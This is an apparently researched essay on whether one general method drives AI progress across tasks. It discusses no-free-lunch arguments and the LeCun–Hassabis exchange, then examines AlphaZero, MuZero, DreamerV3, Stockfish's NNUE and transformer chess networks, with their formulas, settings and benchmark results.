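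The researchers then looked for a matching preference in neural networks. They took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. A convolutional network trained on these images predicted the labels well, even though its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless for a table. They also measured the probability that GPT-3 assigned to number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which a short formula generates. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew more complex. Even untrained language models with random parameters assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences.

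They also question whether people must choose a model by hand for each task. If a developer chose among 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out examples, the chosen model's true accuracy would, with over 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its score. Training so many models is impractical, as they concede. The calculation shows that a model's score can still be a reliable estimate of its accuracy when the model is selected automatically, though it doesn't guarantee that any of the candidates is good.

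These experiments are good evidence that one learner can handle very different kinds of data. They are weaker evidence about which learner is best for each task, because a vision network that does reasonably well on airline tables may still do worse than a method designed for tables. None of the experiments involved a game or a robot. Goldblum and colleagues also note that the transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input and fails at some problems with a recursive structure, even though those problems are simple.

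Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) had already answered objections of this type. In his view, the uniform average was always a tool for comparing algorithms, not a claim about the world. Knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm, because all algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over every possible non-uniform distribution. He adds that attempts to refute the theorem with ideas like Kolmogorov complexity simply assume that certain problems are more likely.

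The boxes illustrate his point. Alternating prizes have as much structure as clustered ones, but the contrary rule wins when they alternate. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values among the points always gives another problem in the set. The three arrangements with exactly one prize form such a set, and each rule finds two prizes in total across them, so knowing that there is one prize doesn't help in choosing a rule. The clustered arrangements do not form such a set, because shuffling can turn 0, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 0. Igel and Toussaint think practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

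Wolpert is right about the logic, but Goldblum and colleagues have the stronger argument about practice. They assume that simple patterns are more common, but they measured real data and found this to be true. Almost everyone relies on some such assumption anyway, since nobody chooses the algorithm that scores worst on held-out data. Wolpert himself points out that, averaged over all possible problems, a scientist who always chose the worst would do as well as one who chose the best.

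The no-free-lunch theorem still implies that a learner that does well must have some bias that suits its problems. It also implies that success on a few test problems does not guarantee success on others unless there is a reason to think they are alike in the relevant way, so AlphaZero's wins at board games do not by themselves show how its method would do with a robot hand. But the theorem does not show that each task needs its own algorithm. One bias might suit all four tasks, or they might need four, and only experiments can show which. The theorem is weaker still for self-play, because Wolpert and Macready later found that some algorithms are better than others, over all problems, at producing a champion player.

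Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses a bias. The algorithm can be entirely generic, and is justified by doing as well as possible given the model. On this account, the same system can combine a shared method with task-specific work. The separate-problems view then depends on how much work it takes to supply a suitable model for each new task.

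### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people seem general only to themselves. He gave chess as an example, saying that people are bad at it because they lack the memory to explore a large tree of moves.

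Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that human brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

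LeCun and his co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people have neither universal nor general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, as being able to adapt to any computable task. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think far from obvious, a person with limited memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

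Neither argument settles the question of AI progress. An ordinary desktop computer is also an approximate Turing machine, but that doesn't help predict when it will be able to fold a towel. Nearly all of the "possible problems" LeCun counts are the patternless ones that Goldblum and colleagues set aside, and a tiny fraction of the total could still include every task that anyone wants done. LeCun and Hassabis agree that finite systems must specialise to some extent, but they leave open how much one such system can cover before specialisation hurts its performance. Answering that would take measurements, which their exchange didn't include.

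### Brundage's general methods for narrow systems

Miles Brundage, who studies progress in AI, set out the moderate form of this argument in 2016, in an article on AlphaGo that the Future of Life Institute published the day before the match against Lee Sedol. By then, deep reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with learning from reward, had worked on Atari games, dialogue and some real robots with little or no manual tuning. Brundage took this as a sign that the methods were fairly general, but he thought the field had mostly shown "general approaches for building narrow systems" rather than general approaches for building general systems.

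A method M can be treated as something that takes a task and returns a trained program, so M(chess) is a chess program and M(Go) is a Go program. M is general if it returns good programs for many different tasks. A general system is a single program that is good at many tasks. A general method doesn't necessarily produce a general system, since M(chess) may be useless at Go. So Brundage can accept that there is a shared method and deny that there is a shared system. He thought researchers would need transfer between tasks, among other things, to get from one to the other, and that general approaches for building general systems had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to Atari or AlphaGo.

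Brundage also had some doubts about the generality of the method. Two of AlphaGo's leading developers, David Silver and Aja Huang, used their extensive knowledge of Go and computer Go to guide the choice of networks and training. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had reached the same strength with its existing Atari algorithm. But he said in advance that comparable strength from self-play alone, or superhuman play at other games with the same kinds of networks, should raise his estimate of the method's generality. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero met both conditions within two years. These results weakened his doubts about the method, but AlphaZero still fits his distinction because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

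The distinction fits language models less well. The general system that Brundage found missing now exists, to a considerable extent, for text.

Calling something a single system can also mislead. A developer could put several narrow programs behind a switch that passes each request to the right one. Users would see one system, but training its chess program would not improve its Go play. A single system supports the shared-progress view only if its parts benefit from common training or a common design.

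The moderate form is compatible with much of the progress coming from a common source, since the same method and chips could produce every narrow system even if no program does more than one task. Brundage's distinction supports the separate-problems view only where what each task still needs, such as data, tuning and expert attention, outweighs the common method's contribution.

### What each form predicts

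The two forms disagree with each other on most of the points where the shared-progress view makes predictions.

| Question | Strong form | Moderate form |
|---|---|---|
| What does a new task require? | New components, or a system designed around that task | New data and a new training run, with few changes to the method |
| Do the best systems for different tasks look alike? | No, and more compute does not make them converge | They may share a design, but have separately trained parameters |
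| Does training on several tasks together help? | A specialist with the same budget does better | The success of the method is no reason to expect it, so researchers have to show it separately |
| Do the fields advance together? | Mostly not | They can, when the common method or hardware improves, with delays where examples are scarce |

Hanson and the 2026 paper support some entries in the strong column more than others. Hanson's argument applies mainly to new components and to systems that grow more complicated as they grow more capable. The resource argument is mainly a prediction about joint training. A speedup in all four fields in the same year would not refute it, because cheaper chips help specialists too.

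If a method moved from Go to robot hands with its settings almost unchanged, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's version but not against Brundage's. A single trained program that matched the best specialists on several tasks, with the same total budget as one of them, would count against the resource argument. It would also count against Brundage's version only if training on one task made it better at another.

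## How far one algorithm works across tasks without retuning

On the shared-progress view, a method that works on one task should work on another without people having to change it much. DeepMind's game programs are a good test of this, because each one from AlphaGo to MuZero covered more games than the last. AlphaGo played only Go, AlphaZero added chess and shogi, and MuZero added 57 Atari games. A later program, DreamerV3, left out the board games but added Minecraft and simulated robots.

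### How AlphaZero learns a game

The neural network that guides AlphaZero's search has two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the board position, θ the network's parameters, p the list of move probabilities and v the estimated result of the game, on a scale where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. In training it runs 800 of them per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. At each step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest value of roughly

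Q + k × P × √N_all / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_all is the number of tries for all moves in that position. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the constant k is about 1.25 in MuZero, which kept AlphaZero's search constants for board games. Suppose the search has made 100 tries. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 tries and an average of 0.10, so it scores about 0.19. Move B has P = 0.3, 20 tries and an average of 0.08, so it scores about 0.26. The search tries B next, even though A has a slightly better average, because it has tried B much less often.

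After the 800 simulations, the share of tries that each move received gives a new list of probabilities, π. AlphaZero picks its move in self-play according to π, plays the game to the end and records the result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures its errors:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted result. If AlphaZero wins a game in which the network estimated v = 0.2, this term is 0.64. The term −π·log p is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the network gives each 0.5, the term is 0.69. It falls to 0.61 when the network matches the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, penalises large parameters. Self-play then continues with the updated network.

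Only the rules and the way people encode the board and moves as numbers are specific to each game. The search formula and the loss do not refer to any particular game.

### What DeepMind took out

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. But AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features of Go, and Silver and colleagues removed or replaced four parts of it to make AlphaZero.

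The biggest change from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero was to stop using symmetry. A Go position can be rotated and mirrored into eight equivalent positions, and AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight. It also rotated or mirrored positions at random during the search so that errors tied to one orientation would average out. Chess has no such symmetry, so AlphaZero did neither, even when it played Go.

AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which is enough for a game without draws, whereas AlphaZero estimated the expected result. AlphaGo Zero let a new version of the network generate games only after it had won 55% of its games against the previous best version. AlphaZero always used the latest version. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with Bayesian optimisation, which automatically uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try. AlphaZero used the same search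 settings for all three games.

AlphaZero didn't use the symmetries of the Go board, so it drew only one-eighth as many training positions from each game as it could have. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, final version in *Science*, December 2018) reports that it still won 61% of its games against a copy of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, 700,000. DeepMind had trained its strongest AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million steps over 40 days, so the result doesn't show that AlphaZero was DeepMind's best Go program.

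### What still differed between the three games

The chess, shogi and Go programs used the same loss, search, network architecture, number of simulations per move (800) and number of training steps, but differed in several other ways.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise (α) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Grids of numbers that describe a position | 119, each 8×8 | 362, each 9×9 | 17, each 19×19 |
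| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Trained parameters | Own copy | Own copy | Own copy |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake an earlier champion program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |

The exploration noise is a random change to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, which makes self-play try moves that the search would otherwise skip. DeepMind scaled the noise in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves, so nobody had to tune it for each game. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues called this noise the only exception to their fixed settings. The Science version adds a second exception, the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training.

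The encoding took more human work, though it needed only the rules. For Go, the network receives 17 grids, one for each player's stones in each of the last eight positions and one to show whose turn it is. For chess, it receives 119. Each of the eight positions needs six grids per player, one for each type of piece, plus two that record repetitions, and another seven grids cover castling rights and similar facts. Chess moves also needed their own scheme, with separate grids for queen-like moves, knight moves and some promotions. These details don't seem to matter much, because when Silver and colleagues replaced the scheme with a plain list of moves, chess and shogi training was slightly slower but ended at almost the same strength. DeepMind also set a maximum length for chess and shogi games, after which the game counted as a draw.

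AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's settings except where the paper notes a change, so most of them came from work on Go. Chess and shogi therefore tested settings chosen for another game, which makes AlphaZero better evidence for a general method than if DeepMind had tuned on all three games together. The evidence is limited because all three are two-player board games with perfect simulators.

The same settings also required different amounts of compute in different games. Self-play ran on 5,000 chips in each game, but for about 35 times as long in Go as in chess. For training the networks, the Science paper lists 16 second-generation chips, while the preprint listed 64.

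### The matches against Stockfish

In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish was probably not at its best. Both programs had one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. The match also used a version of Stockfish from the previous year.

Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, where it stores results to avoid analysing the same position twice. At the 70 million positions per second that Silver and colleagues report, it would examine about 4.2 billion positions in a minute. One gigabyte is about a quarter of a byte per position, so the table could hold only a small fraction of them. VentureBeat also noted that the 2017 claims had not been peer reviewed.

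DeepMind dealt with most of these problems in a 1,000-game rematch for the Science paper. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a Stockfish with a strong opening book (a stored collection of good first moves), as well as matches that started from the opening positions of the 2016 championship.

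AlphaZero also won the rematch, but by a smaller margin. Its score fell from 64%, a lead of about 100 Elo points, to 57.45%, a lead of about 52. Fairer conditions may explain the drop, although strong programs also tend to draw more often when they have more time to think.

AlphaZero also beat Stockfish when given a tenth as much thinking time, which leaves some margin for the difference in hardware. DeepMind ran all of these matches itself. The exact size of the lead matters little for generality, because a method developed for Go reached at least the level of the best specialised chess program after nine hours of training.

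### MuZero learns the rules, and needs a second set of settings

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules to work out which position follows from a move. MuZero, from 2019, learns to predict the consequences it needs. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as three connected functions:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t) turns what the program has observed so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
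- r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k) takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- p^k, v^k = f(s^k) gives move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search works as before, but it moves between hidden states instead of board positions. In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, predicts five steps ahead and corrects its errors in the rewards, the move probabilities and the expected results. A hidden state only has to contain what helps to predict those three things, so it doesn't need to look like a chess board or a game screen. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the hidden states it reaches during the search.

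MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. On the Atari games, researchers measure scores against a human tester:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

MuZero's median human-normalized score over the 57 Atari games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous record holder, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of them. But MuZero failed completely in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it scored 0, compared with 4,753 for the human tester.

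The move to video games took more adjustment than the move from Go to chess.

| Setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Examples per training step | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Weight of a reward one step later | 1 | 0.997 |
| Target for the expected result | Final result of the game | Rewards over 10 steps, then the search's own estimate |
| Error measure for the expected result | Squared error | Cross-entropy over 601 possible values |
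| Choice of past examples | All equally likely | More often those with large errors |
| Input | Last 8 positions (100 in chess) | Last 32 screens and actions |
| Chips for self-play and for training | 1,000 and 16 | 32 and 8 |

MuZero's Atari version had extra layers to shrink the screen images and a different schedule for random exploration. Even chess needed a change. AlphaZero's input had included a count of moves without progress, while MuZero needed 100 past positions as input to predict draws correctly.

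The change in error measure counts more against a shared method than the change in the number of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the number of simulations mainly to save time, and found that Atari results hardly improved beyond about 100. Board games always end in −1, 0 or 1, but Atari points vary enormously in size, and the squared error that worked for board games was less stable there.

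To train MuZero on 200 million Atari frames instead of 20 billion, its developers changed several settings again. For instance, they reused each example 20 times as often and gave the expected result a quarter of its former weight in training. So which settings work can depend on the amount of data as well as the task.

### DreamerV3 and the problem of scale

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the need to retune an algorithm for each task. They tested their algorithm, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks in eight groups: two sets of Atari games, video games with random levels, 3D mazes, Minecraft, small diagnostic tests, and robot control from either camera images or joint measurements.

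DreamerV3 trains three networks together. A world model compresses each observation and learns to predict the next compressed state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. A critic estimates the future reward from each state, and an actor chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn from sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model, so they train on far more experience than is collected from the real environment. Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 does no search when it acts.

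DreamerV3's world model also learns to reconstruct what it observes, and this is the main source of the algorithm's performance. Results suffered much more when the researchers stopped the reconstruction signal from shaping the compressed states than when they stopped the reward signal from doing so.

Fixed settings usually fail because quantities differ in size from task to task. Among the Atari games, for example, DreamerV3 ended with a score of 24 in Double Dunk and about 1.55 million in Atlantis. A learning rate that suits the one would cause wild jumps or almost no movement in the other. Hafner and colleagues therefore compress large numbers with a function they call symlog:

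symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A logarithmic transform turns 24 into 3.2 and 1.55 million into 14.3, leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged, and treats negative numbers the same way. For rewards and future returns, the network instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values whose spacing grows exponentially. The size of a correction then depends on how wrong the probabilities are, not on whether a game's scores are in the tens or the millions.

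A similar problem affects exploration. The actor receives a small bonus for varying its choices, which is negligible when returns run into the thousands but outweighs them when they are tiny. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by max(1, S), where S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Returns between 0 and 20,000 and returns between 0 and 5 are both scaled to roughly between 0 and 1. The divisor never falls below 1 because scaling up very small returns would mostly amplify noise in tasks with rare rewards.

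It helps a world model to ignore much of the picture in a detailed 3D scene, but in a simple game a single pixel can matter. Earlier world models therefore needed a different balance between predictable states and visual detail for each kind of image. DreamerV3 stops training for more predictable states once the remaining error falls below a fixed limit, which lets one setting work for both.

Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. So DreamerV3's single configuration is partly a collection of remedies for problems that occur in different tasks. This fits Hanson's picture of progress through many small improvements, except that the improvements now come in one package that anyone can reuse.

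### What the comparisons cover

DreamerV3 beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in all eight groups of tasks, with fixed settings for both. It also did better than most of the algorithms that specialists had tuned for particular benchmarks. In the 3D mazes, it scored higher after 100 million steps than two rivals had after a billion. On the games with random levels, it only matched the best tuned method, and on Atari with two hours of play, EfficientZero still had the best score. On the full set of Atari games, Hafner and colleagues report better overall results than MuZero with a fraction of the computation, but results on individual games vary widely. DreamerV3 scored about 90 times as much as MuZero in Chopper Command and a fifth as much in Alien.

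The phrase "fixed hyperparameters" also doesn't cover every choice. The learning rate and the algorithm's other settings stayed the same, but the researchers chose the amount of training per step of experience for each benchmark, and it varied by a factor of 32. They used a network of 12 million parameters for the two groups of robot tasks and one of 200 million for the others. Hafner and colleagues describe these as choices about how much computation to use. They found that more training and bigger networks improved results predictably, and that the small network did just as well on the robot tasks. Their description is reasonable, but someone with a new task still has to make these choices.

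Minecraft is the most convincing test, because each training run took almost nine days, which would have made extensive tuning difficult. The researchers used their default settings, and all ten trained agents found at least one diamond. No earlier program had found one without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons. By the end of training, though, the agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The researchers also adapted the game by rewarding 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, holding the jump key down long enough for a jump to work, and making blocks easier to break. Some task-specific work therefore went into the environment, even though the algorithm's hyperparameters stayed the same.

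DreamerV3's robot tasks, including those that involve manipulation, are all simulated. They allowed at most a million steps of experience, which takes longer to collect on a real robot than in a simulator. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the algorithm would control a physical robot hand. Hafner and colleagues also did not test it on chess or Go.

### How sensitive these methods are

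Using the same reinforcement learning settings for every task is a great achievement only if the choice of settings matters. Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019), in *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, complained that DeepMind had explained little about how to choose AlphaZero's settings. They trained a small public version of the algorithm on 6×6 Othello and tried a low, a default and a high value for each of 12 settings.

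Larger values were not always better. With 200 simulations per move, the program was strongest after 60 rounds of training but then fell back to the level of the version with 100. A learning rate of 0.01 raised its strength quickly at first but gave poor results by the end, and 0.001 worked best. The right value also depended on the goal. Training only on the latest round of games gave the lowest error, but keeping the last 40 rounds brought the program to a stable playing strength sooner. Training took 17 hours with 10 games of self-play per round and 88 hours with 100.

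This is weak evidence about the size of the effects. Wang and colleagues trained only one model per value, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and their text and summary table give different batch sizes as the one with the lowest error. They also changed one setting at a time, testing 25 of the 531,441 possible combinations, so they could not tell whether a bad learning rate becomes a good one when other settings change.

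Hafner and colleagues also found that larger systems were sensitive to their settings. Different versions of PPO are known to vary substantially in performance, and they tuned the learning rate, batch size and exploration bonus of their own version before the comparison. They tried several established ways of balancing exploration against reward, but found no settings for them that were stable across all their tasks. Not every algorithm, therefore, would have succeeded with one configuration as DreamerV3 did.

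### General method, or tuning done once?

A fixed configuration can work on many tasks for two different reasons. The algorithm may be insensitive to its settings, or its developers may have searched until they found a compromise. Let J_i(λ) be the score on task i with settings λ. Over n tasks, the price of using the same settings everywhere is

C = (1/n) Σ_i max_λ J_i(λ) − max_λ (1/n) Σ_i J_i(λ)

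Suppose a high learning rate scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, a low one scores 40 and 90, and a middle one scores 80 on both. Tuning for each task gives an average of 90 and the middle rate gives 80, so C, the difference, is 10. If C is small, people can skip the separate tuning.

The comparisons between DreamerV3 and its rivals don't measure C, because they compare DreamerV3 with fixed settings to other algorithms with tuned settings. DreamerV3 could win these comparisons and still have a large C, since tuning it for each task might improve it a lot. If the developers chose the settings on the same tasks they report, even a small C would be weak evidence about a new task. Better evidence would come from testing the algorithm on a task that wasn't used to choose the settings.

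AlphaZero's settings worked without retuning on chess and shogi, two close relatives of Go. MuZero needed different settings for Atari than for board games. DreamerV3's settings worked without retuning on Minecraft, with some help from changes to the environment. The first version of Dreamer handled only continuous control and the second added Atari, so the third version's breadth came after years of finding out what failed on new kinds of task. Much of that breadth probably came from tuning once on a wide set of tasks.

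That is still better for the shared-progress view than it may sound. Brooks objected that human work had moved elsewhere, and the answer depended on whether people could reuse that work. Here they can, at least within the range of tasks the developers covered. But the figure of 150 tasks overstates this range, since 57 of them are Atari games that share a screen, a controller and a style of reward. Eight groups of tasks, some closely related, is a more realistic count. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's own article on the 2018 results, says that systems that are very skilled at one task often fail when the task changes even slightly.

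None of these algorithms set the records in image classification. In principle, a program could treat it as a one-move game with a reward for the right label, but a wrong guess would rule out only one of 1,000 labels, while ordinary training with labelled pictures gives the right answer every time. Search wouldn't help either, because the picture doesn't change in response to the guess. The game programs do share part of their network design with image classifiers. MuZero's convolutional layers, and the shortcut connections that let signals skip some of those layers, both came from research on recognising images.

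## Whether the strongest systems share a design

MuZero's convolutional layers come from image research, but its developers set out to build a general system. Programs built for only one task are a harder test of the shared-progress view. If the view is right, they should still have many of the same parts.

### How Stockfish searches

Stockfish won the main season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in early 2026 for the 12th time in a row. It beat the newcomer Reckless by 59 points to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, was the runner-up in each of the previous six seasons. It lost the 2025 final by 57.5 to 42.5, a gap of about 53 Elo points.

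Stockfish assumes that both players choose the move that is best for them, a rule known as minimax. Suppose it has found that move A leaves it half a pawn ahead after the opponent's best reply. It then examines move B and finds a reply that leaves it a pawn behind. The opponent would choose that reply or a stronger one, so B would leave Stockfish at least a pawn behind, and it can skip the other replies to B without changing its decision. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning.

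The saving can be enormous. If every position has b legal moves and the program looks d moves ahead, with d even, then

positions evaluated by full minimax = b^d

positions evaluated by alpha-beta, at best = 2b^(d/2) − 1

With b = 30 and d = 8, the number falls from about 656 billion to about 1.6 million. The program only achieves this reduction if it examines the best move first every time, so a good engine puts a lot of effort into predicting which moves are best. Stockfish runs a shallow search to sort the moves for a deeper one and uses piece values to decide which captures to try early.

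Its other pruning rules are bets that can go wrong. Silver and colleagues list them for the 2016 version:

- Null-move pruning lets the opponent move twice in a row. If Stockfish's position is still very good, it assumes that a real move would be better still and stops looking. The bet fails in the rare positions where every legal move does harm.
- Futility pruning skips a move if even the largest plausible change in the evaluation would not make it worth playing.
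- Late move reductions search less deeply through the moves that come late in the order.

Alpha-beta pruning would work for any two-player game in which both sides see everything. Many of the other rules rely on knowledge of chess, and AlphaZero uses none of them.

### The network that Stockfish adopted

In 2016 Stockfish judged positions with a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king. In August 2020 its developers added a neural network that does the same job. They call it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and it relies on the fact that a typical move changes very little on the board. In simplified form, the first layer stores a list of numbers w for each piece on each square and adds up the lists for the pieces present. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program doesn't need to add everything up again:

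h_new = h_old − w(knight on g1) + w(knight on f3)

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the neural network evaluation gained about 93 Elo points over the handcrafted one in 60,000 very fast games, and 89 points in 40,000 somewhat slower ones. The developers removed the handcrafted evaluation completely in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024.

In 2017, Silver and colleagues gave a reason to expect trouble from this combination. A neural network makes occasional large errors. AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax can carry the largest error back to the current move. Earlier programs that combined alpha-beta search with a neural network had also lost to faster handcrafted ones. Stockfish has still won every TCEC season since it adopted its network, so the problem can't be very serious if the network is fast enough. On the best hardware,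 Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, compared with about 80,000 for AlphaZero.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) credits AlphaZero with inspiring Stockfish and most other engines to use neural networks. Stockfish's announcement traces NNUE, the type of neural network it uses, to computer shogi. Both accounts could be right, since AlphaZero may have made people more willing to try neural networks.

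Since then, chess knowledge has returned through the network's inputs. The 2020 network received only basic information about the position. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 dropped redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. A large network could presumably compute threats from the basic information, but one that has to run hundreds of millions of times per second has little capacity to spare.

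### From convolution to attention in image classification

A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every place in a picture. A 3×3 grid needs nine weights, while a layer that connected every point of a 224×224 picture to every other would need about 2.5 billion. Because the weights are the same everywhere, the response moves when the object moves, except near the edges:

conv(shift(x)) = shift(conv(x))

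Convolution is also built to focus on neighbouring points. Silver and colleagues note that this suits Go too, because a stone's survival depends on the empty points next to its group.

Vision transformers dropped much of this. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into patches of 16×16 pixels and gave them to a transformer in the way that a language model receives pieces of text. In a transformer, an operation called attention lets each patch i collect information from every other patch j:

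output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here v_j is the information from patch j, and the weights a_ij, which add up to 1, depend on how well the contents of the two patches match. The network still processes every patch with the same parameters, but it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours and how much being neighbours matters.

This freedom made vision transformers less accurate when data were scarce. When trained only on the standard ImageNet pictures, they scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on hundreds of millions of pictures, they scored higher than the convolutional networks and needed roughly a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Sutton's argument predicts this pattern.

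Smith, Brock and colleagues later trained modern convolutional networks on about four billion pictures (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023). Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as published vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. They did not retrain the transformers, so the match is approximate. Still, it suggests that part of the transformers' early lead came from comparison with older convolutional designs, and that with enough data the choice between the two matters little for accuracy.

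EVA-02, the specialist classifier that did best on the relabelled ImageNet pictures, is a vision transformer, but developers still build convolutional networks. In 2025 Meta released DINOv3, a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, along with smaller networks trained to imitate it, some of which were convolutional.

### Transformers in chess

Each 3×3 convolutional layer passes information only one square further, so a network needs seven of them to connect opposite corners of a chessboard, a diagonal a bishop can cross in one move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives this limited reach as a reason to use attention, which connects all squares at once.

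Leela began with convolutional networks like AlphaZero's and later moved to transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit a transformer processes. It kept AlphaZero's kind of search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the full program, one with a 191-million-parameter transformer and one with an older 195-million-parameter convolutional network. The transformer made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger at all three time limits tested. For comparison, the paper cites a gain of about 46 points from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17, after 14 months of work.

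A standard transformer would probably not have done as well, because it needs some way to represent where each token is. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) presents a DeepMind network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and chooses moves without any search. Its method of encoding position treats the squares as a line of text, so opposite corners count as far apart. Leela's network instead adds a bias to the match between two squares:

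match_ij = q_i·k_j / √d + B_ij(board)

The list q_i describes what is relevant to square i, and k_j describes what square j contains. Both lists have length d. The bias B_ij depends on the whole position. In one part of the network, it favours many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end.

Monroe and colleagues tested this bias separately on small networks of about four million parameters. Adding it gained 83 Elo points over a simple fixed encoding, and a network with the bias matched the simpler one with about 60% of the parameters and computation. Attention between squares, the more general part of the design, came from language research, but people had to adapt it to chess to get the full benefit. The same design also set a record for predicting human players' moves, with under a quarter of the previous best model's parameters, so the adaptation suits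 the chessboard in general and not only the goal of winning.

Monroe and colleagues also compared several networks without search. Some chose a move after one evaluation of the current position, while others evaluated the position after every legal move and picked the move that led to the best one.

| Network | Design | Evaluations per move | Operations per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, older | Convolutional | One | 12.5 billion | 2096 |
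| Leela, older | Convolutional | One per legal move | 249 billion | 2168 |
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | Transformer, squares in a line | One per legal move | 427 billion | 2299 |
| Leela, newer | Transformer with chess bias | One | 7.6 billion | 2374 |
| Leela, newer | Transformer with chess bias | One per legal move | 152 billion | 2466 |

The margins of error are 36 to 40 points. The newer Leela network beat DeepMind's with about a fifty-sixth of the computation, but the two also learned from different data, so the bias can't explain the whole difference. Monroe and colleagues trained the Leela network on games in which an earlier Leela had searched 600 positions per move.

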